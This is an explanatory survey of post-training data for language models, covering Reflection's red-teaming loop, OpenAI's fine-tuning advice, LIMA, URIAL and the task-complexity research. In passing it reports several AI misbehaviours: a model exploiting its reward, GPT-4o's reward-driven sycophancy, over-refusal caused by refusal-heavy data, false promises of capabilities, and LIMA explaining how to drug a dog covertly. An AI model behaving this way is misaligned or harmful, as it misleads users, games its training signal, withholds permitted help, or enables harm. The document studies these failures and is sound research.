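Reflection revised its safety data in repeated rounds. In each round, it trained a model, generated prompts to make the model give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, and added the ones that worked to the data for the next round. A model wrote candidate answers with Reflection's safety policy in its prompt, a model judge discarded the bad ones, and another model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then removed the policy from the training prompts. Models did most of the work of turning positions into answers, which a professional writer had done by hand for PALMS.

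*Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar process for training a model on agent tasks. The developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions that tended to go wrong in failed attempts, then generated related cases with corrected actions. They added these corrections to the rest of the data and started again from the pretrained model, rather than continuing to train the preliminary one.

People still had a large part in judging Beam. Reflection kept its alignment runs short and had people evaluate the results regularly, so that it could adjust subjective criteria and notice when a model was exploiting its reward. Every two weeks, it collected new ratings on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators comparing each pair of answers. With early versions of the model, the annotators' preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything the user had asked, but as the model improved,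 it mattered more whether the answer stayed focused. A judge tuned only to the early ratings would have kept rewarding longer coverage after people had stopped wanting it.

Reflection also reports that, before RL began, successive versions of the SFT stage raised the model's Elo rating by about 100 points in the company's in-house tests. That corresponds to winning about 37% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 24%. This is more direct evidence for the value of revision than 01.AI published, although a model did the scoring and the changes went beyond rewriting demonstrations by hand.

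### OpenAI's advice to its customers

OpenAI advises customers to set up their tests before fine-tuning, begin with 50 well-crafted demonstrations, and look at the results. If the model improves, they can try adding more. If 50 good examples have no effect, they should rethink the task or the prompt before adding data.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends fixing the failures that remain by adding demonstrations of the right behaviour and checking the existing ones for problems. If a model offers to schedule meetings when it has no way to do so, a demonstration may have taught it to make that promise. If 60% of the training answers are refusals but only 5% of real requests call for one, the model will probably refuse too often. And if the writers of the demonstrations agree on only 70% of the passages to extract from a text, the model is unlikely to do better.

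OpenAI suggests adding many more examples only after the existing ones are good and well balanced. It expects each doubling of the dataset to bring a similar improvement, and recommends estimating this by training once on half the data and once on all of it. If a model passes 80% of tests after training on 100 examples and 84% after 200, it should pass about 88% after 400 and 92% after 800. The last four points would require 400 new examples, compared with 100 for the first four. OpenAI offers this as a loose estimate and gives no experiments to support it.

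Few customers can still follow this advice on OpenAI's own platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI scheduled its separate testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. For new work, OpenAI now recommends starting with GPT-6.2 Astra, giving it clear instructions and putting a few example answers in the prompt.

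### One revision round in numbers

Suppose a developer has one set of prompts for finding faults and another set of 200 for testing. The model fails 24 of the 200 test prompts. The developer studies its failures on the fault-finding set, writes new demonstrations to correct them and retrains the model. The retrained model passes 14 of the 24 test prompts it had failed but fails four it had passed, which leaves 24 − 14 + 4 = 14 failures.

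| | Passes after | Fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 172 | 4 | 176 |
| Failed before | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The pass rate has risen from 88% to 93%. To judge whether this could be luck, the developer can use an exact paired test, which looks only at the 18 prompts whose result changed. If the new demonstrations made no difference, each change would be as likely to be for the better as for the worse, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 14 improvements out of 18 is

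$$\frac{1}{2^{18}}\sum_{k=14}^{18}\binom{18}{k} = \frac{4{,}048}{262{,}144} \approx 0.015$$

Doubling this, to include equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.03. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but its size is uncertain. Reflection compares models with a paired bootstrap. This draws tasks at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the difference in scores, and repeats the process 10,000 times. With the numbers above, this would put the gain between about 1 and 9 percentage points. Reflection warns that the range leaves out systematic grading errors and differences between training runs. The developer could check for differences between runs by repeating the training with different random seeds.

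Engineers also need to read the four new failures. If the model in these cases is complying with dangerous requests that it used to refuse, the new version may be worse despite its higher score. Reflection was similarly surprised when Beam's alignment model began asking needless follow-up questions after training on tasks where such questions were necessary.

A developer might try ten different sets of new demonstrations, train a model on each and report the best result. Even if none of the sets has any effect, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.031 or lower is about 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or 27%, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.005. The 14-to-4 result no longer passes, because with 18 changed prompts the developer would need at least 16 improvements. Putting all ten sets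 into one training run would avoid the multiple tests, but the developer could not tell which sets had helped, or whether a gain from one had hidden harm from another.

Developers cannot test a revised model on the same prompts they used to find its faults. If they write better answers to the failed prompts and train on them, the model may pass by memorising those answers. Leaving those exact prompts out of the training data does not fully solve the problem, because the new demonstrations still target the faults the prompts revealed. The retest would show whether the model had improved on those faults but would reveal little about other faults.

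Luck also inflates the results of retesting only the failed prompts. Suppose that 12 of the 24 failures came from prompts that the model answers well half the time. About six of them would pass on a second attempt without any training. Retesting the full set of 200 would roughly cancel out this gain, because some similar prompts that passed the first time would fail the second time.

A test set also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions, even if they never train on it. After many rounds, the winning version may have scored best partly by chance on those 200 prompts. New test prompts reduce this problem.

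### What users notice, and how their ratings mislead

Engineers can only test for problems they have thought of, and users often use the model in ways the engineers did not plan for. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. It also said that real use helps reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss.

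Users can contribute prompts as well as opinions. Reflection began many of Beam's training conversations with requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Because many people had sent nearly the same request, Reflection kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster. By contrast, Meta used no data from its own users for Llama 2's supervised fine-tuning stage.

Ratings are harder to use, because people may like an answer that is bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Its answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

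One likely cause was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also changed how the model handled memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

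OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed these doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial and the reward signal both depended on whether users liked the answers, so the trial's good result was poor evidence that the reward was working as intended.

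OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with SFT on demonstrations and then with RL, and it used the thumbs data as a reward in RL. The episode is therefore evidence about using ratings in training, and it does not show that small datasets make models sycophantic. But engineers could introduce the same bias into SFT if they chose demonstrations by their thumbs-up rate. When they read a complaint and write a new answer themselves, they can decide whether the user was right, which they can't do when the reward is calculated directly from ratings.

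OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let interested users test models before release and give direct feedback.

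## The case that a thousand good examples are enough

Yi's developers turned its base model into a popular chat model using fewer than 10,000 dialogues. So few examples probably could not have taught the model to answer people well from scratch. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation called the superficial alignment hypothesis, and tested it by training a model named LIMA on 1,000 examples.

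### The superficial alignment hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". This subdistribution is one part of the range of text that the base model can already write. Web pages contain patient answers to questions, but also sarcastic answers, quiz lists and unanswered forum posts. Fine-tuning makes the model favour the patient answers. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if this is all fine-tuning has to do, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

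The argument needs four premises:

1. Pretraining has already given the model the knowledge and skills that good answers require.
2. The model can also already write as a good assistant would, because its pretraining text contains similar writing.
3. Picking out one way of writing from those the model knows takes little information, so a few examples can do it.
4. The model will carry what it picked up from those examples over to other kinds of prompt.

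A model could need very few examples to pick out a way of writing it already knows, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that one passage in a million in the pretraining text reads like a good assistant's answer, and that such an assistant would be ten times as likely as any other writer to produce each demonstration. Someone who started with odds of a million to one against the writer being such an assistant, and updated them by Bayes' rule, would reach even odds after six demonstrations and 10,000 to 1 in favour after ten. By contrast, someone who had never seen Hungarian could not learn it from ten pages. Fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the argument depends on this difference between recognising a way of writing and learning a new one.

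The conclusion could be true even if the hypothesis is false, since a model might learn something new from a small dataset. A good model trained on 1,000 examples therefore supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

### Where LIMA's examples came from

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. They took most of the examples from websites and wrote the rest.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) | Share of answer tokens |
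|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The researchers took the highest-rated questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, along with the top answer to each if it had a score of at least 10. A program discarded answers that were too short or too long, used the first person or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, the researchers used an article's title as the prompt and its text as the answer, changing "This article" to "The following answer". They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular posts there are often jokes. Many of the answers they wrote themselves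 began by acknowledging the question, which had improved results in early tests.

Only a fifth of the answers were written for the dataset. The researchers selected most of the others using readers' votes and simple filters. Before they trimmed examples longer than 2,048 tokens, how-to articles made up over half the answer text.

The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set, lowering the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ during training. Because held-out loss was a misleading guide to when to stop, they used 50 development prompts to choose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs (about 160 to 310 updates). The figure of 1,000 examples doesn't include this additional human judgement.

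### How LIMA compared with the systems of 2023

The test set had 300 prompts, 230 written by a second group of researchers on the team and 70 taken from Reddit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had significant contact, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than a stranger's would. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with answers other systems gave in April 2023.

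| Other system | LIMA better or equal | Other system better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

The left-hand figures include ties, so LIMA won fewer than 43% of its comparisons with GPT-4. Still, these were commercial products, and OpenAI had trained both of its models with RL from human feedback. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

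The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative about the effect of data, although Alpaca was a weaker rival. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned this model from the same LLaMA base as LIMA, using Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. Since the two models shared a base, better pretraining cannot explain the result. On these prompts, fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples evidently worked better than fine-tuning on 52 times as many of another kind. The evaluation has critics, one of whom argued in the forum post *MetaAI* that the paper was misleading.

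Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers against what the prompt had asked for. They rated 25 excellent, passed 19 and failed six. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training data contained an example in a related format, such as advice or a letter. The other seven prompts were unlike anything in the dataset, so the researchers added 13 more of that kind to test LIMA on 20 in total. Nine of those 20 answers were excellent, seven passed and four failed.

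When one of the unfamiliar prompts asked for a stand-up routine about a power company in the style of George Carlin, LIMA wrote one. The base model's training data presumably included plenty of comedy, so the hypothesis predicts success on a prompt like this. When another prompt asked it to order a pizza, LIMA gave a placeholder instead of a link, then explained that it could not place the order. It failed on 20% of the 20 unfamiliar prompts, compared with 12% of the original 50, but 20 prompts are too few to show whether the difference is real.

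### What a few added examples changed

The best evidence in the paper comes from sets much smaller than the 1,000 examples. LIMA's training data contained only single exchanges. In ten live conversations its replies were coherent and referred back to earlier turns, but in six of the ten it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. They held ten conversations with the new model, using the same starting prompts.

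Training on thirty dialogues raised the share of excellent turns from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Across ten whole conversations, the new model was significantly better in seven and level in three. Turns within a conversation depend on one another, so the numbers are less precise than they look, but the change is large. The base model must already have had most of the ability to hold a conversation, because thirty dialogues could not have taught it that, and the examples made the ability much more dependable.

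Six examples improved LIMA's handling of complicated formats. In early experiments, the model often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. Zhou and colleagues added six demonstrations with such requirements, including a product page with set headings and a list of questions and answers based on an article. The model could then write a marketing plan for a coffee shop under the headings the user had asked for, although the dataset contained no marketing plans. The researchers tested only a few prompts and printed two, so they showed that the ability can appear after six examples but did not measure how reliable it is.

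LIMA did less well on safety. Thirteen of its training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers wrote answers that refused some or all of the request and explained why. After training, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20.

LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the user only implied the harm. One user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural". LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Pretraining had probably taught the model to associate secretly drugging an animal with wrongdoing. If so, 13 examples were not enough to make it use that knowledge reliably. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model will apply the lesson to other kinds of prompt.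 Zhou and colleagues also gave no results for a model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how many of the 24 safe answers were due to them.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out what made the dataset effective, Zhou and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different data. They generated five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade them on a six-point scale.

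To test the effect of prompt diversity, the researchers fine-tuned one model on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange and another on 2,000 from wikiHow. Both sources had good answers, but every wikiHow prompt was a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The researchers point out that the two sites differ in other ways too, so variety may not fully explain the result.

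"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of data quality by comparing training on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. Filtering raised the average grade by about half a point. But the filters also removed first-person answers and limited length, so the experiment measured consistency of style as well as quality.

In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", the grades of the model's responses levelled off as the number of filtered Stack Exchange training examples increased up to 16-fold. This is expected if the examples only have to identify a style, because more examples in the same style would add little information. The result is weaker evidence that 1,000 examples are enough in general, because all the added examples came from one source and the smaller model trained more stably on at least 2,000 examples than on 1,000.

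Zhou and colleagues did not present LIMA as a finished product, since an unlucky random choice of words or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. They also found that writing good examples took a lot of mental effort and would be hard to scale up.

### Aligning a base model with a prompt

If a base model already has the abilities of a good assistant, a suitable prompt should bring them out without further training. Solaiman and Dennison suspected this in 2021 but could not test it with their full dataset.

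Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first examined which words alignment changes. They gave a question to a fine-tuned chat model and recorded its answer. Then, for each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice, and at 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. They called the remaining 7.8% of positions shifted. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model was trained without RL, gave similar results. Shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", which organise an answer or set its tone. In an answer about dog breeds,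 the base model agreed with the chat model on "Chihuahua" and on the facts about the breed's size. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

These results fit the hypothesis well, but the method makes the two models more likely to agree, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had begun. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% amounts to about 16 shifted tokens, and without them the base model might have written something quite different. The shifted tokens also include "sorry" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues group these with matters of style, but such a word at the start of an answer can determine whether a model helps someone commit a crime.

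Later work on RL showed that changing a few tokens can make the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a base model with versions trained by RL to solve mathematics problems. One version's token probabilities were almost unchanged at over 83% of positions, and another's at over 98%. But inserting a small fraction of the RL model's token choices into the base model's answers progressively recovered the improvement in accuracy, and replacing a similarly small fraction of the RL model's choices with the base model's removed it. The team also found that RL mostly shifted probability between tokens that were already plausible candidates in the base model, which supports the idea that training selects from existing abilities. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than RL did.

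Lin and colleagues went on to align base models with a fixed prompt, a method they named URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three example questions with answers. The answers are a list of types of renewable energy, advice to a detective on lawful interrogation, and a refusal to say how to torture a friend who stole money. They open with a greeting and end with a friendly remark, and two of them include numbered lists.

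The test used 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful requests. The average scores were as follows.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not listed | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, compressed | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

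URIAL beat the developers' own fine-tuning on two of the three models. For Llama 2 70B, the safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96. It still reached 4.88 when Lin and colleagues kept only the renewable-energy example, so the model did not need an example of a refusal to start refusing, and the general instructions were probably enough. The style of the examples mattered more than their subject. Llama 2 7B scored 4.33 with the three fixed examples and 3.72 with examples retrieved from a collection of 800,000 to match each question. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still require training.

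### What later tests of URIAL found

URIAL did less well on an established benchmark. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. The base GPT-4 model averaged 6.50 with URIAL, while OpenAI's chat version averaged 8.99. The base Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, and Meta's chat version scored 8.74. On the opening question, URIAL beat the official chat model only for Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used themselves. URIAL did worst on follow-up questions, probably because its prompt contains only single exchanges.

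Part of URIAL's success also came from settings that Lin and colleagues had not discussed. They always took the model's most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the opening questions with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This weakens the case for URIAL but supports the hypothesis, since it suggests that some base models can follow instructions passably without examples.

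Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that examples convey only a style. Zhao and colleagues put six examples in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and paired each answer with the wrong question, which left the style of the answers unchanged. The model scored 2.13 on opening questions, compared with 7.81 with the correct pairing and 6.25 with no examples. At the very least, the model was also picking up from the examples how an answer should relate to its question.

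Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. For Mistral 7B, the two methods did about equally well on opening questions with up to 50 examples. Adding more than 10 to 30 examples to the prompt helped little, but fine-tuning kept improving as the dataset grew to 4,000 and nearly matched the official chat model. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match what prompting achieved with 20 or 30. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, although none of the training examples contained a follow-up.

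Even three examples helped somewhat in fine-tuning, which favours the view that the models already had the abilities. However, these models kept improving past a thousand examples. The plateau that Zhou and colleagues found may partly reflect their single source of examples, or their grader.

### Task complexity

Zhou and colleagues measured alignment by counting examples, while Lin and colleagues counted shifted tokens and showed that no weights had to change. Words such as "knowledge" and "format" are also vague enough that supporters and critics can read the same result in opposite ways. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues aimed to define the hypothesis precisely in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

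They begin with a task $T$, which consists of a range of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule $S$ for scoring outputs. A program $P$ takes an input $x$ and produces an output $P(x)$, and its score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

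For school mathematics problems, such a program would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand language, plan a solution and calculate. With a trained language model to call on, the program could be far shorter. The conditional complexity lets the program use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

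Here $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The difference between the two complexities is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a short program is enough to get a high score from a pretrained model on many complex tasks of practical interest.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of these programs. The first contains example answers to put in the prompt, the second contains training data and fine-tunes the model on it, and the third contains a small set of added weights, such as a LoRA. A program's length includes its examples or weights and its code, but not standard software libraries.

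A language model can compress its own fine-tuning examples, and text that it predicts well takes few bits. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and the end marker 0.5, that answer takes 2.3 + 1 = 3.3 bits. This is the SFT loss of 2.30 nats converted to bits. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens took two bits each on average, the whole dataset would take 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. The model's 65 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 130 gigabytes.

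### Short programs for good scores, long ones for the best

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The code in their prompting programs takes up 3,704 bits, so if this was one of them, its compressed prompt was only about 650 bits. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a human translation. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic or French, so pretraining must have supplied nearly everything these programs used.

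Other researchers reached a similar conclusion by limiting how many weights they trained. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

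Higher scores cost far more. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program about as large as a small image file, roughly 1.2 million bits. The last six percentage points therefore took about 275 times as many bits as the program that reached 72.2%, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The smaller models needed these lengths to reach the best scores that the researchers could get from them:

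| Base model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

SmolLM3's three billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 48 billion bits, so the best program the researchers tried was about as long as a complete new set of weights. A shorter program that works as well may exist.

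After full post-training, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and for both smaller models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped further. Abilities that had required megabytes or gigabytes to bring out now needed about a kilobyte. The developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could explain part of the effect.

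This finding limits what we can conclude from LIMA. Olmo 3's post-training used 60,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's dataset contains. That training made strong performance easy to reach, which a short program had not done, so most of the work in a modern post-training run may go toward raising a good score to the best one. The finding also helps explain why OpenAI now tells customers to start with a few examples in the prompt. Its current models have already been through post-training, and a short prompt can draw on that as well as on pretraining.

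### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

The case for small datasets depends on whether the base model already has the ability being trained. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) introduces a measure, in bits, of how much a model learns from its training data that helps it predict new examples. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, instruction following and other tasks. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments linked this difference to what the model already knew.

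This is good support for the premise that selecting an existing behaviour takes little information. But a thousand examples may be plenty only if pretraining has already made the behaviour easy to elicit, and far too few otherwise. Researchers have since extended the argument to small datasets for reasoning, where the same condition applies.

### What the new definition leaves to choice

The restatement settles one dispute. Lambert and others argued that if the knowledge were already in the model, a few examples should bring performance to its maximum, and that on many tasks they do not. That finding is compatible with the hypothesis once it includes a target score, because a short program can reach 72.2% even if no short program reaches 85%.

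But someone still has to choose a target score and decide how short a program must be to count as short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to do either, so they report the whole range of lengths and scores. Their estimates can show that a short program is enough to adapt a model, but cannot prove that a long one is necessary, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. They also could not measure how long a program would have to be to do these tasks without a language model, so the claim that the tasks are complex to begin with is plausible but untested.

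A short program can still take a large dataset to produce, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program. They trained their LoRA programs for GSM8K on 395,000 examples, but counted the resulting weights and not the examples. Only the programs that include their own training data bear directly on whether a thousand examples are enough.

They measured performance on mathematics, translation and verifiable instructions, all of which a computer can mark. They describe models as "adapted" to these tasks rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. Applying the definition to honesty or refusals would require a scoring rule and a decision about which prompts to average over. The choice of prompts can matter a lot. With the same 13 safety examples, LIMA would meet an 80% target on the full set of sensitive prompts but fall 20 percentage points short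 on the malicious ones.

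## The case that small datasets teach manner and not substance

Most of the evidence for LIMA and URIAL came from people or language models choosing which answers they preferred. A rater may prefer an answer because it sounds like a good assistant wrote it, whether or not it is right. Critics think a small dataset mainly teaches a model to sound like a good assistant and leaves its knowledge and reasoning roughly as they were after pretraining. They agree with Zhou and colleagues that the examples teach style, but think something important is still missing.

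### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims on models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights. The main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots. The largest training set had 150 million tokens, about 200 times as many as LIMA's.

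About 70 crowd workers compared answers from the imitation models with ChatGPT's on 255 held-out prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More training data hardly raised the ratings, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

On benchmarks, however, training on the conversations did not improve the models' scores for general knowledge, coding or factual question answering, and sometimes lowered them. ChatGPT scored 31% on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

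| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

For the last row, Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten questions from the benchmark's validation set and had it write 6,000 more in the same style, with answers. The models improved on the task their examples covered. The researchers argued that developers would need a far larger and more varied dataset, or a better base model, to match ChatGPT on all tasks.

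Some of these differences may come from format. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned to chat may lose marks for giving a correct answer in a full sentence, while training on 6,000 short answers teaches the format the benchmark requires. The dataset also consisted of whatever people had posted, without the selection that went into LIMA. But a thousand well-chosen examples contain even fewer facts, so better selection is unlikely to have supplied the missing knowledge.

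### Why raters reward style

The imitation models quickly learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. To estimate the closest possible match, they also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | Base model | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
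| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The researchers asked ChatGPT and the imitation model how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong, which only someone who knew the subject would notice.

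Raters can see layout and confidence at a glance, but checking facts takes time or expertise. If a rater checked the facts in one comparison out of five and otherwise picked the answer that looked better, a wrong but well-presented answer would beat a plain correct one 80% of the time. Eric Mitchell notes in his dissertation that annotators often prefer a more eloquent answer to a more factual one.

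Model judges can make the same mistake. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. The mathematics demonstrations had a terse, unusual layout, which may have biased the judge against the model trained on them.

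GPT-4o was a better judge on questions that require combining facts, such as which government post a certain film's star later held. The model trained on 1,000 questions of this kind was right 36% of the time, compared with 21% for the LIMA-trained model, and GPT-4o preferred its answers by 57% to 20%. Since a judge can prefer the more accurate model on one task and the less accurate model on another, developers need to check its preferences against known answers.

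### Format after a hundred examples, reasoning after thousands

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the number of demonstrations. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each task's data allowed. A model's score $P$ approximately followed a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $D$ is the number of demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The fitted curve gives 36% after 100 demonstrations, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. The value of $b$ determines how much more data helps.

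| Task for Llama 3 8B | Demonstrations available | Relative gain from ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 | 35% |
| Combining facts | 2,700 | 34% |
| Following instructions, with demanding examples | 5,000 | 21% |
| Following instructions, with ordinary examples | 15,000 | 12% |
| Coding | 10,000 | 10% |

To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, when the models learned to break a problem into smaller questions and mark the final answer. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and beyond.

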